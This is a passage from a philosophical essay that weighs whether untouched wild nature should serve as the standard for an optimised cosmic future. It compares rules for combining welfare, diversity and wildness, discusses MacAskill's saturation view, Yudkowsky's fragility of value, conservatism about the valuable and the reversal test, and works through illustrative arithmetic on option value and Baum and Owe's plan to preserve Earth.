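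The draft also explains why suffering would probably appear on the new planets. Pain is a simple and effective way to keep animals from injuring themselves, and experiments suggest that punishment changes behaviour more reliably than reward, so selection should favour pain wherever animals evolve. This is a good reason to expect some suffering, but it doesn't show that suffering would predominate, since an animal that feels pain quickly may also be good at avoiding what causes it.

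### Peppiatt's case for waiting

Caleb Peppiatt's book-length critique of space settlement covers factory farms, wars and digital minds as well as wild animals. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), argues that people should not do a thing now if it meets four conditions:

- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a real risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can say how large the catastrophe would be.
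- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe at present.
- People can postpone it without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt says that seeding other star systems and founding independent colonies that can expand further both meet all four. Peppiatt treats settlement within the Solar System separately, and thinks governments may be able to control it more reliably.

Seeding meets the first condition, because nobody could recall microbes that had taken hold on a planet light years away. The last condition is the most open to doubt. The universe is expanding, and Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, reports Soryl and Sandberg's estimate that three galaxies move beyond our reach every year, taking about a billion potentially habitable planets with them. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose, a thousand years of delay would lose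 about 3,000 of them, or 0.000015%. A thousand years of research into animal minds would be worth that loss, unless humanity is likely to die out in the meantime and lose the whole opportunity.

If animals have already evolved on other planets, waiting won't prevent their suffering, because they would go on starving and eating each other even if humans never arrived. Peppiatt criticises the hope that settlers could reliably relieve such suffering. That doubt is reasonable for human settlers, but the genie might be able to do it. If it could, leaving the universe untouched would mean that its owner had chosen not to help those animals.

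## How several values combine into one verdict

Anyone who thinks that wild animals suffer terribly and that wild places are precious has to decide how to combine the two beliefs into one verdict. Pluralism may help defenders of nature, because a living planet has some welfare, plenty of diversity and a great deal of wildness, while a universe of hedonium has only welfare. Whether it does help depends on the rule for combining values, and rules that all look reasonable rank the living planet first, second or last.

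### Three futures and several rules

The scores at the top of this table are invented. They only need to be roughly what someone might give after accepting that welfare, diversity and wildness all matter.

| | Living planet | Happiness-tiled cosmos | Varied civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Diversity | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Wildness | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| **Sum** | 17 | 100 | 71 |
| **Sum, welfare capped at 10** | 17 | 10 | 21 |
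| **Sum, wildness counted ten times** | 107 | 100 | 89 |
| **Product** | 60 | 0 | 1,080 |

If the scores are simply added, tiling wins easily, even though two of the three values count against it. This is partly because welfare is scored up to 100 and the others only up to 10. If each point of wildness is counted ten times, the living planet comes first. Pluralism alone doesn't determine how many points of welfare a point of wildness is worth. Baum and Owe both accept that diversity has value but give it very little weight.

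A cap limits how much welfare can contribute to the goodness of a world. With a cap of 10, the varied civilisation comes first and tiling falls below untouched nature. Tiling stays below untouched nature as long as the cap is under 17, and if the cap is under 6, untouched nature also beats the varied civilisation. An ugly consequence of a hard cap is that the people of the varied civilisation could lose five-sixths of their welfare without lowering the total.

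Multiplying the scores gives zero to any future that entirely lacks one of the values, such as tiling. The choice of units no longer affects the ranking, since doubling every wildness score would double every product. But the ranking does depend on where each scale's zero is set. Adding 2 to every score changes the products to 288, 408 and 2,728, which moves tiling above the planet. Identical tiles are a fair zero for diversity, but a zero for wildness is harder to find because nobody fully controls even the most carefully designed object.

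Some pluralists would rank the values and consult a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Tiling is best and the living planet is worst if welfare comes first, but the living planet is best if wildness does.

All this assumes that life on the planet is slightly good for its animals. If its welfare score is −20 instead of 1, its sum is −4, with or without the cap, because the cap limits only how much welfare can add. The smiley-face cosmos, which scores zero on everything, then ranks above the planet with its forests and reefs. The product falls to −1,200, and making the planet wilder or more diverse would lower it further, so multiplication makes sense only for values that can't go below zero.

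### Values with no exchange rate

There may be no correct number of welfare points equal to one point of wildness. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them both. If these three values are incommensurable, the rows that add scores together are meaningless, and the only safe comparisons are those where one future is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The living planet, with its original score, is better than the smiley-face cosmos in all three respects, so it is better overall. No two of the three futures in the table can be ranked this way, because each is better than the others in some respect.

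A less drastic view is that many exchange rates are reasonable, and one future is better than another only if all of them agree. Suppose a point of wildness could be worth anything from 1 to 20 points of welfare. At a rate of 1, the totals are 17 for the planet, 100 for tiling and 71 for the varied civilisation. At a rate of 20, they are 207, 100 and 109, which reverses the order, so no pair can be ranked. If the reasonable rates run only from 1 to 5, tiling comes first and the planet last at every rate. People who say that values are incommensurable therefore still have to say how wide the range of reasonable rates is.

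Two futures that can't be ranked aren't necessarily equal. If the planet and the varied civilisation were exactly equal, adding one point of diversity to the civilisation would make it better than the planet. Under the wide range of rates, the two still can't be ranked after that addition, because the planet is far ahead at one end of the range and far behind at the other.

Using nature as a minimum standard could mean requiring an optimised future to be at least as good as nature, or only requiring it not to be worse. A future that can't be compared with nature fails the first test but passes the second. On the wide range of rates, a universe filled with hedonium would be such a future.

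### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how hard it would be to reach a mostly great future. They think the future's value may behave like a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the ideal, and so would one of happy and very diverse engineered drones.

They illustrate this with a toy model in which the future's value is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages one-half, but their product averages only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, about fourteen times as much. They compare this to a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's overall wellbeing may be much closer to the average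 than to that of people without such a problem.

Multiplying scores can rate wild nature very low. The planet's product in the table is above zero only because of which values were listed. If created works were a fourth value, with scores of 0 for the planet, 0 for tiling and 9 for the civilisation, the planet's product would drop from 60 to 0 while its sum stayed at 17. That seems too harsh. Multiplying is plausible when one good depends on another, as knowledge may be worth little to someone in constant agony, but a coral reef's value doesn't depend on there being a library.

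Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, on that view, a future with at least half of the achievable value is very unlikely, say below 1%. They call a view easygoing if such a future is likely. Both definitions assume that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. Whether a view is fussy therefore depends partly on what people will probably do. The view that a good cosmos is a wild one is fussy if people will probably settle other star systems, and easygoing if they probably won't.

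They think most plausible views are fussy. On an unbounded view, value has no upper limit, and in the version they take most seriously, it rises in proportion to the resources used well. A superb civilisation confined to the Milky Way would then achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Using all the galaxies isn't enough either, because the best uses of matter are probably far better than most others. They cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

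On bounded views, value has an upper limit, but the limit may make little practical difference. If it applies to the universe as a whole, everything humanity does will probably shift the total only slightly, since the universe is huge and may contain many other civilisations. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is almost straight, so value would still rise nearly in proportion to resources.

The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. This view takes a universe without humanity's influence as its zero, which is close to using nature as the comparison. It then matters whether the limit applies to good and bad things separately. Suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 without reaching it, and that the same formula measures how bad *x* units of bad are. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one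 with 5 units of good and none of bad.

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula to good and bad separately, then subtract | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Subtract first, then apply the formula | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The separate method sets a very high standard in a large universe. If one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, then one solar system's worth of misery, anywhere among billions of galaxies, is enough to lose half the achievable value. A universe full of living planets could hardly meet that standard, because each planet would contain so much starvation and disease. The joint method sets a lower standard but has odd results. A million galaxies of good and a million of bad would cancel out, and adding a single utopia around one star would then make the future mostly great.

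If most plausible views are fussy, matching wild nature falls far short of doing well, unless, on the right view, an untouched cosmos is already close to the best. The argument is more convincing for unbounded views than for bounded ones, because a bounded view without a precise formula can avoid both difficulties. Such a view would fall outside Moorhouse and MacAskill's classification, though it might describe what most people think.

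People who are unsure which view is right face the same problem when combining whole theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three views. On one, which is unbounded, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future, and on the other two, which are bounded, it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the same assumption, they should then have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices between options of a known size, which is absurd. There is no neutral unit for comparing theories, just as there is none for comparing welfare with wildness.

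### Value that saturates

MacAskill's own proposal, in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, combines welfare with variety without simply adding or multiplying them. He represents every possible kind of experience as a point on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each point has a lamp, which starts out dark. A good experience sends current to the lamp at its own point and to those nearby, and a better experience sends more. Extra current brightens a lamp less and less, so its brightness can approach a maximum but never reach it. The value of a world is the total brightness of its wheel, minus that of a second wheel lit by bad experiences.

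A simplified version has nine cells in a square, and a cell that receives *x* units of current has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). Ignoring spill into neighbouring cells, nine units in one cell give a total brightness of 0.9, while one unit in each cell gives 4.5. With spill included, a single kind of experience can light at most six cells, so its total stays below 6 however many copies there are, while a varied world can get close to 9.

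The full theory would need trillions of trillions of cells, and one kind of experience would light only a tiny part of the wheel. A second identical life of bliss adds almost as much value as the first, and diminishing returns become important only when the number of copies is astronomical. Until then, the theory gives nearly the same results as adding up welfare. It also treats near-copies much like exact ones, so an optimiser gains little from the trivial variations that *Replication Ethics* raises as a concern.

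MacAskill's main argument for counting variety as a value starts with a single life. Someone choosing an immensely long life would probably not ask for the best possible moment repeated endlessly, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If variety is worth having within a life, it may be worth having across lives too. He also argues that the first of something often seems special. Reaching the South Pole first is a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth time, and Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than the latest replica. This second argument is weaker, because originals may matter for historical reasons that don't apply to experiences. The first is strong enough to put the burden of proof on people who think repetition is harmless, although they can reply that a single life forms a whole in a way that the lives of strangers don't.

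Like Livermore's view, saturationism violates the Pareto principle by letting variety outweigh welfare. MacAskill points out that anyone who values the natural environment for its own sake must also reject the principle, because a change that slightly benefits everyone but ruins the environment could be bad overall.

MacAskill doesn't apply the theory to wilderness, but some consequences are fairly clear. A lifeless galaxy lights neither wheel and is worth nothing. A living planet could be surprisingly valuable, because bats and octopuses may light parts of the wheel that no human or digital civilisation would think to light. Replying to readers of Forethought's draft, MacAskill says that a future with a wide range of lives derived from human ones, but nothing alien, might still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. The animals on one planet would surely also achieve only a small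 fraction. Wildness itself also adds no value under the theory, so nothing of value would be lost if an optimiser replaced wild bats with well-fed digital ones that had all the same good experiences.

### Variety that nobody notices

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that people prefer a diverse world because it is better for its inhabitants, who get to meet others unlike themselves. That could well explain much of the preference. Testing whether it explains all of it requires a case in which nobody can notice the variety.

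*The Reified Referent*, a critical essay on saturationism, argues against valuing variety for its own sake. It imagines two beings in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither being has any reason to prefer either world. Saturationism ranks the first world higher, which the essay says makes sense only if one imagines a spectator who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast. It makes the same objection to valuing biodiversity for its own sake, because a rare lizard doesn't know it is rare, and its rarity exists only for someone cataloguing species.

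The example will lead many people to feel that the two worlds are equally good, but the general argument is weaker. The difference between a massage and a meal is a real fact about the two experiences, whether or not anyone compares them, so valuing it doesn't require an imaginary spectator. Total welfare is also something that nobody feels. The essay acknowledges that this is puzzling, and replies that a total at least counts only things that somebody feels. That is a clear statement of welfarism, but people who value species or variety already reject welfarism, and the sealed rooms will not give most of them a new reason to accept it.

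Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees with MacAskill that a varied future is better than a future of copies but argues that saturationism is wrong about why. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and Mill, it argues that people develop by meeting others unlike them, and that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit whom. Mill wanted societies to permit "experiments in living" so that people could find out. On this account, variety is valuable as a means of discovery, and a philosopher who lists all worthwhile experiences in advance skips that process. The essay adds Karl Popper's point that if knowledge grows, nobody today can anticipate what people will know only tomorrow.

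This is sound advice for a civilisation that is still learning, and MacAskill concedes that the map has no independent basis and is designed to give plausible results. But discovery can't fully explain why variety matters. If variety mattered only because it helped people find out which life was best, then once they knew for certain, they would have no reason not to copy that life everywhere. Many people would still object. Cosmos Institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it has to rank them, even if it does so without a formula.

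If variety is valued as a means of discovery, wild nature has a limited role. Evolution has produced animals built in an enormous number of ways, and biologists learn from them. Nature is then valuable to people who still have something to learn from it, but not in a galaxy that nobody will study.

Another objection is that the value of a new life can depend on lives that have nothing to do with it. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, which criticises a different theory of population ethics, makes the general point that if the value of adding a life depends on who has already lived, a couple deciding whether to have a child might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Under saturationism, the value of a new wild planet would depend on whether similar animals had lived elsewhere. MacAskill replies that the effect is negligible unless the lives are both very similar and extremely numerous,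 and that if trillions of exact replicas of Egypt had already existed, it would be natural to prefer something new.

That reply is persuasive for a finite universe. In an infinite one, every kind of experience might already exist infinitely many times, in which case another good life would add nothing. MacAskill answers by using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that a good life would still improve such a world by an infinitely small amount. It is doubtful whether an improvement that small gives us much reason to care.

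### Whether suffering should saturate

The second wheel, for bad experiences, causes the most trouble. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of one kind of suffering to a world that already contains vast amounts of it makes that world hardly any worse. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion. MacAskill calls this the problem of "cheap suffering". In such a world, it could be right to create any number of additional tortured lives for the sake of one new life barely worth living.

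If suffering instead adds up without limit while happiness is capped, even tiny risks of suffering can decide the verdict. The theory would then rank a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering above near-certain bliss on a far larger scale, if the bliss came with a minute chance of enough lives slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill wanted to avoid that sort of gamble. Setting the lower limit much further from zero than the upper one delays the first problem but doesn't remove it. MacAskill considers the treatment of suffering the strongest argument against saturationism, and adds that every bounded theory has a similar difficulty.

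The choice could determine whether wild nature is judged good or bad. Most of the 9,998 doomed offspring of the pair of fish die in similar ways. If the badness of their suffering saturated at a low level, further deaths would barely count, and a living planet could be judged good because its misery was so repetitive. Seeding a billion planets would be much less than a billion times as bad as seeding one. That can't be right, since starving is no less bad for a fish because others have starved before it. MacAskill's version reduces the problem by setting the saturation point astronomically high, but then the theory is close to simple addition for any one planet, and gives little new guidance about whether its animals' lives are good on balance.

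A reader of Forethought's summary of the view raises another worry, that an optimiser could design an enormous number of complicated lives, each containing very good and very bad experiences that almost cancel out. If all the experiences were sufficiently different, none would saturate, and enough of these lives could outweigh both a universe of bliss and a great deal of added torment. MacAskill accepts that a world of such "rollercoaster" lives might be better than a smaller world of excellent ones, and doesn't find that repugnant. The lives of wild animals may be the closest existing example of rollercoaster lives.

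### How fragile value is

If values multiply, losing any one of them entirely ruins the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends a broader version of this idea in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that any future not shaped by detailed and reliable inheritance from human values will contain "almost nothing of worth".

Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out one thing. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery and love, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would spend eternity deceiving itself. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings with pursuits that no human could follow, but thinks it will come about only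 if somebody wants it and works for it. Otherwise, the likely result is something like a universe of paperclips.

In the first example, the verdict depends heavily on how the values are combined. A mind that endlessly replays one blissful experience has kept welfare but lost diversity. Multiplying the scores in the table gives its future a value of 0, while adding them gives 100. Yudkowsky doesn't state a rule, and someone who thinks bliss is good however often it recurs has no reason to call that future worthless.

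The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a more formal argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) and finds the best candidate in what writers on AI call "extremal Goodhart". Two standards can agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones. Among fruits, for example, sweetness is a fair guide to energy, but the sweetest substances chemists have made provide hardly any energy in the amounts people use. An optimiser with a slightly wrong standard of value would search a vast range of arrangements for the one that scores highest. If its standard no longer agrees with the right one at that extreme, the arrangement it finds will probably be no better by the right standard than one picked at random.

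Carlsmith doesn't think this is conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, who observed that Yudkowsky's examples are special kinds of small difference. Deleting a value altogether is different from getting its weight slightly wrong. In the table, changing the weight of wildness from 1 to 2 doesn't change the order of the sums.

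Carlsmith's other doubt is that the argument implies too many people have disastrous values. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition, or with blissful experiences inside a machine. If small differences in values are fatal, these friends are no better than paperclip-makers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each of which would find the others' universes worthless. Nobody could trust anyone except themselves, and perhaps not even themselves, since reading a good book might change their values. Carlsmith thinks that many people's ideal futures would be far better than paperclips by other people's standards. People's ideals might really be that far apart, so his doubt doesn't refute the fragility thesis, but its defenders need evidence about how large a difference in values has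 to be before it becomes disastrous.

He also suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent that controls everything and optimises as hard as it can. Human societies have relied on laws, shared norms and the fact that nobody has all the power, and have never depended on everyone having identical values.

### What no one's values shaped

Read literally, Yudkowsky's thesis implies that a planet of forests and wild animals is worth almost nothing, just like a universe of paperclips, because no one's values shaped it. Yudkowsky remarks that a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist. That fits a lifeless cosmos, but animals do witness their world, and some of them play, bask in the sun and look after their young. If such lives can be good, they are a counterexample to the literal thesis, unless "almost nothing" means very little compared with what a whole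 universe could hold.

Human beings are another counterexample to the claim in *Value is Fragile* that valuable things appear because something that values them acts to create them, since the first people came from a process that valued nothing. Yudkowsky knows this and calls evolution's stupidity "morally miraculous" for having produced us. People evolved among fruit trees, clear water and other animals, which helps explain why Earth's wild places seem so good to us. It is also a reason not to expect the same of places where our ancestors never lived, such as an alien forest, which might strike us as drab or revolting.

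The argument from extreme optimisation doesn't apply to wild nature either. Natural selection optimises for reproduction, but it works by small steps, and its many lineages limit one another's spread. If a plant could turn the whole planet into copies of itself, it presumably would have done so already. A rainforest is diverse partly because no species in it has displaced all the others, which is similar to Carlsmith's point about human societies.

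Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes a "fundamental mistrust towards Nature" in the outlook behind such arguments. Someone with that mistrust can still love forests, but would deny that we can rely on nature to produce good things, and so would see no reason to use it as a model.

The word "shaped" is also ambiguous. People who decide to leave a galaxy alone have shaped its future, in the sense that they could have done otherwise. If that is enough, a galaxy they deliberately spared could satisfy Yudkowsky's condition, but an identical one they never noticed could not. It would be strange for one to be magnificent and the other worthless when they contain the same stars and animals. The thesis is more plausible as a prediction about what powerful minds with other aims would make of the universe. It does not cover a galaxy without such minds, whose value depends on the welfare,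 diversity and wildness it contains.

A higher total score may not settle what anyone is entitled to do. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that a being bent on making hedonium has the same reason to use existing creatures for their atoms as one bent on making paperclips, since each could put the atoms to better use by its own standards. He thinks decent agents give some weight to what others want and respect certain boundaries, even when they could improve what lies on the other side. He imagines Lex, who visits a peaceful civilisation that spends its resources on paperclips, and thinks Lex should mostly leave it alone even if he could seize its factories and make something better. Carlsmith also asks, without answering, whether wild animals have rights to their territory. If they do, founding the varied civilisation there could wrong them even if it made the universe better.

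## Caution, and keeping part of the cosmos wild

Someone who knew how to score every possible future might still hesitate to use a genie's only wish to bring about the best one. They might feel loyal to what already exists, or fear that the wish would go wrong. Either feeling can support leaving things alone by default. But people can be as loyal to cathedrals as to coral reefs, so loyalty doesn't favour untouched nature in particular, and the fear should shrink as people learn more.

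### Keeping what something better could replace

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen, a political philosopher, thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one values the first statue only for its beauty, when the statue itself deserved their care. A large enough improvement could still outweigh the bias.

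A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes the essay, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists Cohen's three grounds for the bias. A thing may matter because of its relationship to particular people. It may also matter as the particular valuable thing it is, regardless of who cares about it. And people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves.

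Cohen mostly discusses valuing a thing as the particular thing it is, which doesn't favour nature over human works. One of his favourite examples of something worth preserving was All Souls, an Oxford college. The idea gives the genie's owner a reason to spare the reefs and colleges of Earth, but no reason to spare a bare moon unless the moon has some value of its own. If the genie had already built the varied civilisation, the same idea would be a reason to keep its cities rather than return their planets to the wild.

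Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, argues that Cohen's rule to preserve whatever is valuable for its own sake would protect some of the wrong things. Pleasure is good for its own sake, yet nobody has reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it. If that is right, there is no reason to keep the happiness-tiled cosmos once somebody discovers a better kind of happiness to fill it with. The rule also favours existing replacements over lost originals. Suppose scholars owned a medieval forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could recover the real one only by destroying the forgery. Most of them would presumably do it, but Cohen's rule favours keeping the forgery because the original no longer exists. In the same way, it would favour keeping a timber plantation over restoring the ancient forest that once stood there.

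The philosopher Samuel Scheffler bases the reason for preserving things on people's attachment to them. Attachment requires acquaintance, so on this view nobody has reason to preserve a planet they know nothing about. Nebel thinks we do have reason to preserve distant planets and untouched wilderness, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones.

Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and continuing to exist is good for it. Creating a replacement doesn't make up for the loss, because the replacement would not have been worse off if it had never existed. This works well for people and animals, but it applies to forests only if bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem. Nebel accepts that claim, but Newman, who argued that a lake can't be better or worse off, would not. It is even harder to say what would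 be good for a cloud of hydrogen. Nebel also thinks that grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, so even if the proposal covers ecosystems, it gives wild things no advantage over made ones.

### Respect for what nobody controls

Accepting some things as given comes closer to favouring nature. In *On green*, Carlsmith explores a similar attitude, named after a colour in a scheme for sorting personalities. People with a lot of green respect things they didn't make and don't control, such as old forests, and are wary of remaking the world to suit their aims. This is partly prudence, because it is foolish to tear something down before understanding what it does, and partly ordinary concern for the creatures that live in the forest. Carlsmith suspects that these reasons don't fully explain the attitude.

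He may be right, but people fail to control things other than nature, such as other people's choices, a living language and a neighbouring civilisation. They fail to control the malaria parasite too, and hardly anyone wants to treat it with respect. Anyone who admires this attitude therefore can't rely on lack of control alone to decide which things deserve it.

What counts as given also changes between generations. A child born among engineered gardens would see them as part of the world she was given, and might think it arrogant to let them run wild. Respect for what is given concerns how to treat things rather than which future is best. The genie's owner could leave a galaxy alone out of respect while believing that an optimised galaxy would be better. Such respect can therefore support a presumption in favour of leaving nature alone, but it doesn't justify using nature as a model.

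### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of people's preference for the present state of affairs is status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. They cite a study in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

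To detect the bias, Bostrom and Ord suggest asking anyone who opposes increasing some quantity whether they would also oppose reducing it. If they would, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. That is rarely true, so they should explain why it is true in this case. If they can't, they are probably biased. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, but it works for any quantity that can go up or down.

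Someone who objects to bringing life to dead planets, but also thinks it would be terrible if an asteroid sterilised Earth, has to explain why the universe happens to have the right number of living planets. For some quantities, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, Bostrom and Ord accept the explanation that evolution has already found the best amount. That explanation doesn't work for living planets, because nothing has ever selected universes for having the right number of them.

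A lover of wildness can give a better answer by saying that they care about the amount of human control and want less of it everywhere, including on Earth. Bostrom and Ord allow a similar answer from Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes the genetic enhancement of children and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. A consistent preference for less control passes the test, but it is demanding, since anyone who holds it should want to give up farmland as well as spare galaxies that nobody has reached.

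Bostrom and Ord add a second test. Suppose a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment. Years later, the poison starts to disappear. Nobody would add more poison to stop people from becoming cleverer than they used to be, which suggests that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the poison.

A similar argument could be made about planets. A burst of radiation sterilises the surface of a living planet, and people seed a dead one to make up for it. Ages later, microbes from deep underground repopulate the first planet. It would be monstrous to sterilise the second planet to bring the total back down, so perhaps an extra living planet would have been good all along. This argument is weaker than the one about intelligence because Cohen's view offers another explanation for why people should not sterilise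 the second planet. It is now an existing thing of value, and people can have reason to keep it even if they never had reason to create it.

Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the reversal test also has less force against very large changes. The wider the range a change covers, the more likely it is to contain a peak, beyond which further change makes things worse. Rebuilding a galaxy is a very large change, so someone could welcome small improvements and dread a complete rebuild without being biased.

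At the end of the paper, Bostrom and Ord speculate that people's preference for "the natural" may come partly from status quo bias. That could explain why someone defends the meadow they grew up beside. It is a less obvious explanation for the love of wilderness, because most people live in towns and the bias would make them favour built surroundings.

### When nature is worth risking

Fear that the wish would go wrong gives a different sort of reason to leave nature alone, and simple arithmetic shows how strong it is. Let *S* be the value of an optimised future that succeeds, *F* the value of one that fails, and *N* the value of untouched nature. If the chance of success is *p*, optimising has a higher expected value than leaving nature alone when *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *N*, or in other words when

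*p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

The table shows the chance of success that makes the gamble worthwhile, with success worth 100 and the other values invented.

| Value of nature | Value of failure | Optimise if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | −50 | 37% |
| 10 | −50 | 40% |
| −20 | −50 | 20% |
| −20 | 0 | Any chance is enough |

A failure worth 0 might be the smiley-face cosmos, while one worth −50 might be a cosmos full of minds in pain. Allowing for the second kind of failure affects the answer much more than a modest change in nature's value does. Doubling nature's value from 5 to 10 raises the threshold by only about three percentage points, whereas lowering the value of failure from 0 to −50 raises it by more than thirty. In the last row, nature is so full of suffering that even a guaranteed failure would be an improvement.

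In this argument, nature is just what people keep if they don't gamble, so it doesn't have to be a model of anything. A stable civilisation of ordinary towns and farms could fill the same role. If that civilisation were worth 30 and failure −50, the gamble would be worth taking only if the chance of success exceeded 53%.

### Waiting before choosing

So far the owner has had to choose between optimising now and never optimising, but waiting is often better than either. Suppose the chance of success is 50% and failure is worth −50. Optimising now is then worth 25 on average, compared with 5 for keeping nature. But if research could first reveal whether the attempt would succeed, people could go ahead only if it would, and otherwise keep nature. That is worth 52.5 on average.

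The extra 27.5 points are what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping both possibilities open. This benefit depends on failure being hard to reverse. If people could turn a cosmos of smiley faces back into stars and forests, they could try, look at the result and try again. Leaving nature untouched usually keeps the choice open, since people who spare a galaxy this century can still optimise it in the next.

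Even a little learning would be worth a long delay. Research that raised the chance of success from 50% to 51% would add 1.5 points. A thousand-year delay would lose at most 0.000015 points, because it would put about 0.000015% of the reachable galaxies out of range, according to the estimates used in the earlier reply to Peppiatt.

The more serious drawback of waiting is that people might lose the opportunity. If humanity died out and left nature as it is, the owner would get 5 points instead of a chance at 100. A gain of one percentage point in the chance of success is worth waiting for only if the risk of losing the opportunity is below about 7%. If waiting would reveal for certain whether the attempt would succeed, a risk of up to about 58% would be acceptable. Both limits would be lower if someone with terrible aims might seize the galaxies in the meantime.

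A trial could provide information at little risk. Someone with technology more flexible than a genie could optimise one lifeless planetary system, study it for a few thousand years and then decide about the rest of the universe. The trial would have to be contained, because a machine designed to spread could carry a failure across the universe.

Caution doesn't protect everything wild equally. If a rainforest containing undescribed species burned down, nobody could recover what was lost, and the same is true of a library of unique manuscripts. But one cloud of interstellar hydrogen is much like another, so burning some of it closes off few possibilities. And once people have learned all they are likely to learn, caution no longer gives them a reason to wait. Anyone who wants to leave a galaxy wild forever therefore needs to think that wildness is valuable, or at least deserves respect.

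### Preserving Earth and optimising the rest

Baum and Owe propose an option between leaving everything alone and rebuilding everything, which they call the Earth-Cosmos Binary. People would preserve Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other Earth life, and optimise the rest of the accessible universe. Baum and Owe set out the idea in their 2022 preprint. Baum then published it as sole author in the journal *Futures* in April 2026, and calls it "a rough proposal" in *Publications*.

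The plan doesn't settle where the boundary goes, what standard the genie should optimise for, or what people should do on Earth. Humanity could go on changing on a preserved Earth as long as it didn't die out, and the technology that rebuilt the galaxies might also bring large improvements there.

Baum and Owe arrive at the plan by considering what they call the Difficult Question, which is whether people should replace humanity with something better in every morally relevant way if every human would die as a result. One intuition is that they should, because the result would be better and favouring humans just for being human is a prejudice. Another is that nobody should have to bring about the deaths of their friends, family and everyone else they care about. Both intuitions are strong, and Baum and Owe don't claim to refute either. They try to give people who hold either one most of what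 they want.

That is possible because Earth is so small. Apart from starlight and five space probes, life on Earth has barely interacted with anything outside the Solar System. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom had already suggested a much larger reserve, in which people keep the whole Milky Way and turn almost everything else within reach into hedonium.

Even that would take very little from the optimisers. If they can reach 20 billion galaxies, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose, and all galaxies are equally useful, leaving one unused gives up 0.000000005% of the total. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, so giving up the Milky Way loses roughly as much as starting four months late. Leaving only the Solar System unused would give up at most a hundred-billionth of that.

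The cautious case for keeping part of the cosmos wild assumes that the preserved region does no harm. On the strictest bounded views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, one solar system's worth of misery could cancel half of the whole universe's potential value. Starvation and disease among Earth's wild animals might then greatly reduce the value of a future that includes the reserve. An optimiser with such a view would insist on relieving the animals' suffering first, and anyone who wants to keep Earth wild would probably refuse.

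There is also a political case for the plan. People who disagree about what to do with the cosmos might fight over it, and a war between nuclear powers could destroy civilisation before any optimisation began. A division that leaves Earth alone might be acceptable to all sides. Baum and Owe think a voluntary agreement is also fairer, but they admit that it would affect countless beings who can't take part in the negotiations, such as animals and the future inhabitants of the optimised galaxies.

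### Earth as a hedge

Preserving Earth also provides some insurance. If the genie turns everything else into smiley faces, Earth will still have its people and forests, as long as the failure doesn't reach it. Baum and Owe make this point without figures, but we can take some from the gamble above.

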